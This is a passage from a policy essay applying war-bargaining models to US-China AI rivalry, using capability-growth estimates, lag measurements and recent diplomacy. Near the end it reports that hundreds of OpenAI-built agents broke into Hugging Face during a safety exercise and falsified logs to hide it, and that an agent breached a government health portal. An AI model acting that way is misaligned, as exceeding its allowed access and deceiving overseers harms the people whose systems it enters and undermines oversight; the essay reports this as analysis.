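Suppose that D is four months behind R and that both sides' capabilities double every four months. R then always has twice D's capability, so p stays at 2/3. Steady exponential growth with a constant lag therefore does not shift power. But if the doubling time falls to two months while D stays four months behind, R's lead grows to two doublings. R then has four times D's capability, and p rises to 4/5.

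The ratio is always 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. The table gives p for a four-month lag:

| Doubling time | Ratio of capabilities | p if a = 0.1 | p if a = 1 | p if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 4 months | 2 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 months | 4 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1 month | 16 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.996 |

A common difference function is

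p = 1/(1 + e^(−b(x − y)))

where b plays the part of the exponent. Measure capability by the length of task that an AI system can complete, and let R's systems start at four hours and D's at two. With b = 0.35, p again starts at 2/3. Both sides keep doubling every four months, and D stays four months behind:

| Months from now | R's capability | D's capability | p, ratio function | p, difference function |
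|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 0.67 | 0.996 |

With the difference function, R is almost certain to win after a year, even though D's lag in time has not grown. At the usual cost of war and a discount rate of 5 per cent, R's chance of winning rises enough to meet the cumulative condition for certain war. D has no reason to fight if the ratio function is applied to the same data.

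### Units, and strength that does not come from AI

Theory does not settle which function to use. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) restates two axioms that the economist Stergios Skaperdas proposed in 1996. More effort must raise a side's chance of winning, and a third party's entry must leave the relative odds of the first two unchanged. Together, these axioms imply that p = f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)) for some increasing function f, which can differ between the two sides. This gives the ratio function if f is a power of x and the difference function if f is an exponential.

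Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe four ways to derive contest functions, and all four yield the ratio function. That makes it a reasonable default, but does not determine the value of *a* for AI in war. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends a version of it for electronic warfare, where a countermeasure is more likely to work if its owner has outspent the other side, but this describes only one of the many engagements in a war.

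The choice also depends on units. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling adds the same number of points, so a constant lag is a constant difference, and p stays constant even with the difference function. Steady growth is safe if going from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks matters as much in battle as going from 16 hours to 32, but very dangerous if each extra hour matters equally.

Even with the ratio function, a constant lag leaves p unchanged only if AI is all that counts. Suppose the two sides have equal conventional forces, AI adds to them, and R's AI is always worth twice D's. As the strength R gets from AI grows from a tenth of its conventional strength to ten times it, p rises from 0.51 to 0.65. If AI strength doubles every four months, this takes a little over two years. At its fastest, p rises by 8.7 percentage points a year, about twice the rate that would lead D to attack if R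 made the offers. Power shifts even though the lag in months stays the same, because AI grows from a small part of each side's strength to most of it.

That rise can't take p above 2/3. If D makes the offers and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, a rise of 0.17 is too small to cause a war, however fast it happens.

### How fast AI systems are improving

METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. In January 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). These figures depend on which tasks METR includes. Revising the set of tasks shortened the estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

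The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar estimates for hacking tasks. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of task the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results marked a lasting change, partly because the two models completed nearly all of its longest tasks. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, at the same 80 per cent reliability.

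### How far behind the followers are

No public study compares the AI capabilities of two governments. The nearest substitute is the gap between closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found for the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. They measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, and found it was 8 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

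A lag measured in months can be misleading because new models arrive in steps. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The followers were therefore more than eight months behind when measured by OpenAI's progress, about twice the four-month figure.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model in that study was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI and its American counterpart later tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

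The next table combines AISI's range of lags with METR's doubling times, using the ratio function with a = 1. It mixes hacking tasks with software tasks, so it shows only how much p depends on which published figures one picks:

| Doubling time | p with a four-month lag | p with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 0.72 | 0.84 |

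A follower's lag in months can also shrink while the gap in capability widens. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 over the same period, the leader's capability rose from 2 times the follower's to 2.25 times.

If a = 1, a change in the lag of a few weeks a year could be enough to cause an attack. With a four-month lag, a four-month doubling time and the usual values for the cost of war and the discount rate, the follower would attack if the leader made the offers and the lag grew by more than about five weeks a year. If the lag were shrinking, the follower would be the rising state, and the leader would attack if the follower made the offers and the lag shrank by more than about three weeks a year. AISI's estimate has a range of three months, so it is too imprecise to show whether the lag is growing, shrinking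 or steady. If a = 0.1, the lag would have to grow by almost nine months a year before the follower attacked.

### What the measurements leave out

The biggest gap in this evidence is its lack of coverage of military use. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and research. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI warns that its results do not show how AI would perform against real, defended systems. AISI's estimate of the lag also covers only hacking. A country's AI might trail a rival's by five months at finding software flaws and by five years at guiding drones, or the other way round.

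The split between open and closed models only roughly matches the split between China and the United States. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, but OpenAI has published an open-weight model and Alibaba has kept one of its strongest models closed. Any government may also have secret systems.

Measuring only the lag in quality also leaves out quantity, because a state with more chips can run more copies of its AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to combine the two for AI that does research, counting each ECI point as equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 per cent more computing power. An 8-point lead would then be equivalent to between 3 and 11 times as much computing power, and a follower with that many times as many chips could make up the difference. The estimate comes from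 two separate studies of older models on different tasks, and nobody has made a similar estimate for war.

### Capabilities that appear at a threshold

Even if test scores rise steadily, p may change in jumps. Jumps matter because they prevent R from taking its gains in slices that D will tolerate, as at Fearon's river border.

One reason to expect jumps is that some capabilities are of little use until they are complete. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. An attacker that can't retry failed steps and gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the whole attack only 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the success rate is 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent it is just over half. A modest, smooth improvement in each step can therefore produce a large jump in how often the whole attack succeeds.

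AISI's results include something similar. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated attacks. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The improvement came between two versions of the same model, so an outsider who watched only for new releases would have missed it.

A short lag would not protect D if R crossed a military threshold. Suppose that p is 0.5, that a new capability will raise it to 0.9 in a year, and that D will copy the capability four months after that, returning p to 0.5. D knows that R could win a quick war during those four months. With the same cost of war and discount rate as before, the cumulative condition holds, so D or R would start a war at some point even though R's advantage would have been temporary.

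Power might shift smoothly because wars rarely depend on one capability. If twenty separate abilities each add two points to p and arrive at different times, p rises gradually even though each ability appears suddenly. Similarly, METR's trend is smooth because it averages over 228 tasks. The argument is weaker for the few capabilities that could decide a war alone, such as a reliable way to disable an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them, and no public test covers such capabilities.

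### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also accelerate. If better AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time shortens, and a lead of a few months puts the leader ahead of its rival by a much larger ratio.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to accelerate progress without any more researchers or computing power. They call that self-sustaining acceleration. Better AI raises research productivity, more productive research makes the algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three effects is greater than 1:

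return to research × extra research productivity per ECI point × ECI points gained from more efficient algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year and research inputs have roughly tripled too. They estimate the last term at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between computing power and ECI. Each ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

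Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point, compounded. They base this on the 16-point difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent, and on later reports from engineers at Anthropic that AI made them four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

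But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a compatible result, that self-sustaining feedback can take hold before anyone sees progress accelerate. It also finds that progress can be rapid without this feedback.

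Several facts suggest that the feedback is strengthening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. When the company compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, its 2025 models did better half the time and Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures come from companies that sell the systems, and while the larger share of computing shows that OpenAI values the help, it does not show how much faster its research has become.

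Any acceleration might also fade. However many ideas AI produces, researchers may need more computing power to test them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit, so progress would slow once the easy improvements were gone. Acceleration might also be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. AI might then transform hacking well before it changed logistics or command.

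Two of the paper's authors wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that none of the evidence for these obstacles is overwhelming, and called their calibration "very loose". In an August 2025 survey that the paper cites, superforecasters put the chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029 at 8 per cent, and experts put it at 20 per cent.

If AI progress sped up and then slowed, p would rise and then fall back. R would pull ahead during the acceleration because it reaches each stage first, and D would catch up once progress slowed. Even a brief peak in p is enough to give D a motive for war, for the same reason that a temporary threshold advantage is. Cunningham and colleagues list large imbalances between states among the likely effects of acceleration, since even a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power.

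### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that advanced AI could also let a larger economy pull away from smaller ones. Countries growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, whatever that rate is. But if AI and robots can do all kinds of work, the paper argues, a country can use its output to build more of them, and they produce more output in turn. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy, so the larger country grows faster.

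Suppose that R's economy is twice the size of D's and starts by growing at 10 per cent a year, while D's grows at 5 per cent. If each country's growth rate stays proportional to its output, and p is R's share of their combined output, then:

| Years from now | R's growth rate | R's economy relative to D's | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 50% | 6 | 0.86 |
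| 9 | 100% | 11 | 0.92 |

In the first five years p rises by less than 2 points a year, slowly enough for peace if R makes the offers and the discount rate is 5 per cent. In the ninth year it rises by 6 points, which is too fast.

Forethought considers several objections. If the rest of the world trades freely, it acts as one large economy, and a single country can outgrow it only by starting with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. The strongest objection is that followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer technologies that the leader has to discover. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, and foreign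 factories would use those services to make the new machines.

The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It notes that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth very much. It also sets aside the possibility that other countries would respond with force, which is the main danger in the bargaining models. Export controls or secrecy that preserved a lead could provoke that response.

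### Slow deployment

All these calculations assume that a state can use its best AI as soon as it exists. Businesses, at least, have been slow to adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. Politics may cause further delays. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

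If armed forces adopt AI as slowly as firms do, p will change over years, even if the models improve every few months. Differences in adoption speed may then matter more than the lag between models. If R's best AI is four months ahead of D's but R takes six months longer to put it into service, the AI R's forces use will be two months behind that of D's forces.

But slow deployment can also lead to a sudden shift in power later. Tanks and aircraft take years to build, whereas a state that already has the computers can deploy a new hacking system in days. A government might leave its best AI unused for a year because of procurement rules or doubts about reliability, then deploy it within weeks during a crisis. D would then face three doublings at once, even though the models had improved steadily.

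## Which assumptions hold between rivals in advanced AI

Writers who apply the bargaining models to AI disagree mainly about the models' inputs, such as how far one side's chance of winning a war could rise and what an attacker would lose by attacking.

### What the published arguments assume

The LessWrong essay on AI competition and war assumes a very large shift of power. It gives a country that builds ASI alone a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. In the models' terms, p jumps close to 1 and R cannot credibly promise to share its gains. If rivals could rely on getting a share of the new wealth, they would gladly accept it instead of risking nuclear war. The essay therefore looks for ways to make such promises believable, such as AI lie detectors for leaders and an ASI that would refuse to help its own government disempower other countries.

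In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon rejects this assumption for nuclear states. He argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people) could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's weapons in one strike or stopping every one from arriving. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it. The defender can add decoys, hide submarines in large lakes and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even perfect missile defence would not stop the defender from smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities.

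Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear states to auctions, which go to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, AI could raise a state's probability of winning disputes over marginal territory, but not a war for a nuclear state's survival. That would limit the total shift in power, which in the models protects peace more reliably than a slow shift does.

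Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Fearon's argument is therefore better evidence about what AI can do than about whether D will refrain from attacking.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In the first case the leader is D, because its advantage is about to shrink. The simple bargaining model gives almost the same result in both cases. At the usual cost of war and a discount rate of 5 per cent, a rise of 0.4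 in R's chance of winning over a year makes war certain, whether the rise is from 0.1 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 0.9. The cases could differ if the state with the monopoly expects a lower cost of war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. MAIM assumes that rivals can detect such a bid in time and stop it without unacceptable consequences.

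Formal models of AI rivalry are also beginning to appear. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Competition becomes fiercer when the model includes decisive new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first. A separate race model from RAND suggests that states will keep accelerating until they have some way to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

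These results are more pessimistic than Powell's partly because neither side in a prisoner's dilemma can offer the other anything in return for restraint. The basic game therefore cannot show whether compensation would have kept the peace.

### War costs more than a fifth, and sabotage much less

The running example assumes that a conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits. A nuclear war would destroy far more, while a cyberattack on a data centre might destroy almost nothing. The next table shows how much the share destroyed matters when p = 0.3. Its last column assumes a discount rate of 5 per cent and very short rounds.

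| Share of the benefits destroyed (d) | Lasting rise in p that makes conflict certain between very patient states | Fastest peaceful rise if R makes the offers, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | None is large enough | 21.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.55 |

In the top row, no shift makes war unavoidable, because p cannot rise by more than 0.7. D might still attack if R made the offers and gained strength very quickly.

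The bottom rows apply only to a conflict that destroys little and settles everything, such as a cyberattack that leaves R helpless. Most sabotage would only delay R. To see how much D gains from delay, suppose that D makes the offers, that δ = 0.95 with one-year rounds, and that R's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.4. When d = 0.2, this shift is far too small to cause a war, but after it D's share of the benefits will fall from 0.76 to 0.68.

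Now suppose D can sabotage R's programme once a year, and each attack postpones R's rise by a year. D loses 0.02 of a year's benefits per attack, including whatever it must concede to keep R from retaliating with war. That leaves D with 0.74 a year, worth 14.8 over the whole future. If D lets the rise go ahead, the most R can give it is all the benefits for one year and 0.68 a year after that, which is worth 13.9. D therefore attacks every year to postpone a shift that would not have led to war.

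The result depends on how long the damage lasts. If R could recover in three months, an attack would spare D a loss of only 0.02, no more than D would lose by attacking. This is one reason to favour making AI industries more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack.

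When sabotage has only minor drawbacks for the attacker, the threat of it can also deter R from investing, which is the effect MAIM relies on. But in Debs and Monteiro's game, it leads to more attacks on an R that has not invested. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

There is fairly strong evidence that sabotage is feasible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassinations and covert damage to equipment among the possible methods, and notes that states have used or considered nearly all of them against nuclear programmes. He expects some attacks to be too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. If an attempt has almost no downside, a state may try it even with a small chance of success. There is much less evidence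 about the models' most important input, which is how long such an attack would delay a leading AI programme.

### Frequent talks that leave the balance of power aside

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and both governments expect a fourth meeting in December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. The two sides held the first session in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round is set for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

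Before the November meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes.

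VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the meeting include that agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. News searches in late November found no report of a separate session of the dialogue. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

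These meetings are about as frequent as the doublings in AI capability that METR and AISI have measured. But they are not rounds of bargaining as the models define them, because the two sides divide nothing in the AI talks. Bessent treated the agreement on human control and the race for the strongest AI as separate, and said that the United States must stay ahead in the race. The closest thing to a fixed-term deal is the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

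In the models, the length of a bargaining round makes little difference to the risk of conflict, so the pace of talks matters less than the lack of an agreement covering the shift in power. The public evidence that no such agreement exists is good, although the governments could be discussing more in private.

The talks themselves also cost little compared with what is at stake, but verification would cost more. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff. Even that system would only cover accidents, and reporting accidents is much easier than checking how powerful a model is.

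On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. If the United States is R, the rising state, this is the more dangerous arrangement, because R sets the terms and can change them alone. If China is R because it is catching up, the declining state is setting the terms, and the restrictions slow China's rise. Current measurements of the lag are not enough to determine which state is R. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

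### What each side can see

The assumption of complete information fails most clearly. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, so outsiders could not simply buy access and test it. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure systems that handle work lasting more than 16 hours. Even the developer of such a system may not know how much it would change p, and a rival government knows less.

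Visible equipment does little to show whether a country is using its computers for civilian or military work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show this. He favours agreed safety standards with audits, and access to new chips as a reward for compliance.

Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed would help. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long stretch before AGI when neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks competition makes developers cut corners, which causes accidents and leaves their systems insecure. In the bargaining models, Kreps's proposal would reduce uncertainty but speed up the shift in power. It would help only if D stopped attacking on suspicion and R could still compensate D for its faster decline. Her proposal also needs openness,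 which competing developers and governments have reasons to avoid.

Uncertainty makes conflict more likely in most of the models, although D has no reason to attack over a rise it fails to notice. Fearon adds that if each side may have hackers inside the other's military networks, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, which could mildly discourage attacks.

Spying supplies some of the missing information, and it can also reduce the loss from falling behind. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and use it more effectively. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy work that China hoped to copy. If Chinese leaders think this way, R's advance partly benefits D, and the models overstate D's motive for war. Mueller offers this as a possibility, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders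 intend.

### Patience and a prize that decides everything

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting, "But whoever wins SI wins," using his government's preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence". A leader who believes this has good reason to hurry. Racing for a lasting prize means giving the future a great deal of weight, even if the haste looks like impatience. In the models, giving the future more weight makes a declining state readier to fight.

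The belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage also affects how fast power shifts. Frelinger and Mueller argue that this belief drives an all-out race. The balance of power, p, may stay the same if both sides speed up equally, but it shifts faster if one speeds up more than the other. The discount rate then soon stops mattering, because few governments care so little about the future that they would let a very fast shift happen without acting. Short time horizons therefore help prevent conflict mainly when power shifts slowly.

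How much a leader's term in office matters depends on when the shift comes. Trump's term ends in January 2029. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies will then need more than a few years to absorb it. A president who cared only about his own time in office could ignore a shift that late. But Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer by 2027, in which case much of the change would come during Trump's term.

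The Straits Times reported that Trump also told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if both men mean it, the promise expires when either leaves office. It would therefore do little to reassure a patient D, which also cares about what happens after that.

The evidence on how much leaders discount the future is weak. It consists largely of public remarks, which politicians may make to win support at home, and of forecasts that differ by years. It therefore seems unsafe to count on leaders' short-sightedness to keep the peace during a fast shift of power.

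### Whether present benefits can cover future losses

In the models, small steps keep the peace because R can compensate D out of the present round. For AI, D's losses may lie mostly in the future, while the benefits available now are modest. The table shows how much D must receive each year to keep it from attacking, as a multiple of everything in dispute that year. It assumes that R makes the offers, that rounds are very short, and that p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and the discount rate is 5 per cent.

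| Speed of the shift, in points a year | What D must receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 2.16 |
| 50 | 8.56 |

At 50 points a year, R would need more than eight times what the two sides are arguing over.

Growth makes the problem worse. The models hold the benefits constant, whereas AI might make the things in dispute more valuable every year. If they grow at a steady rate g, the highest safe speed falls from ρ[p + d/(1 − d)] to

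(ρ − g)[p + d/(1 − d)]

With growth of 3 per cent a year, the limit in the example drops from 2.75 to 1.1 points. As growth approaches the discount rate, the limit approaches zero, because one year's benefits become a tiny part of what D stands to lose.

R can add benefits from outside the dispute, which makes compensation easier. The United States and China trade on a large scale, and they have proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other. But Trump has said he would reject AI regulations that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". If that figure is roughly right, these tariff cuts would compensate for only a small part of a lasting loss in AI. Territory is even harder to use as compensation. The United States does not own Taiwan and could not transfer it to China in small parts.

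Chips might be better compensation, because selling them to the follower would also slow its decline. Chadefaux's proof that rivals can avoid war by bargaining over power supports this kind of deal. The most advanced chip that China could license in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second tier. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead. The two sides are therefore making little use of the most obvious form of compensation.

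This assumption probably fails if AI shifts power quickly, and its failure makes conflict more likely. The public record is good evidence of what the governments have offered each other, but it cannot show how much more they could offer in a serious crisis. Nobody has measured what is in dispute.

### Governments and the firms that move p

The bargaining models assume that a state either controls its own rise or rises on a known timetable. Private firms build the leading American AI systems, and the government has only partial influence over those firms. It can restrict chip exports, as it did in November. But Triolo's remarks to VOA imply that it would need a system requiring major developers to report serious incidents before it could warn China about them.

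The firms do not always control their own systems either. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. China would find it hard to tell a similar breach of one of its military networks from deliberate sabotage, and might retaliate even if nobody in Washington had ordered an attack.

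Weak control also undermines the kind of deterrence Debs and Monteiro describe and the grand bargain Frendem and colleagues describe. Both require that R's government can choose not to arm. If a company can move p by training a new model, the government may not have that choice.

But D may also have less to fear from a government that cannot use its companies' technology. Mueller mentions that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control AGI built by an American laboratory. Suppose p is 0.3 now and would rise to 0.8 next year with government control, but stay at 0.3 without it. With D making the offers, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, war is certain only if D thinks the chance of government control is above 56 per cent. A public programme to bring the laboratories under military direction could raise D's estimate above that threshold, even if it also made American promises easier to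 keep.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose including the firms in a cartel of leading states and AI companies. Members would agree on standards, such as special hardware or verifiable watermarks, to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since members could sell to governments at higher prices and outsiders might lose access to large markets. D could then track the part of R's progress that matters most for war without inspecting all of it. The proposal works only if civilian models are not put to military use, but a government under threat could try to convert its best commercial model within weeks.
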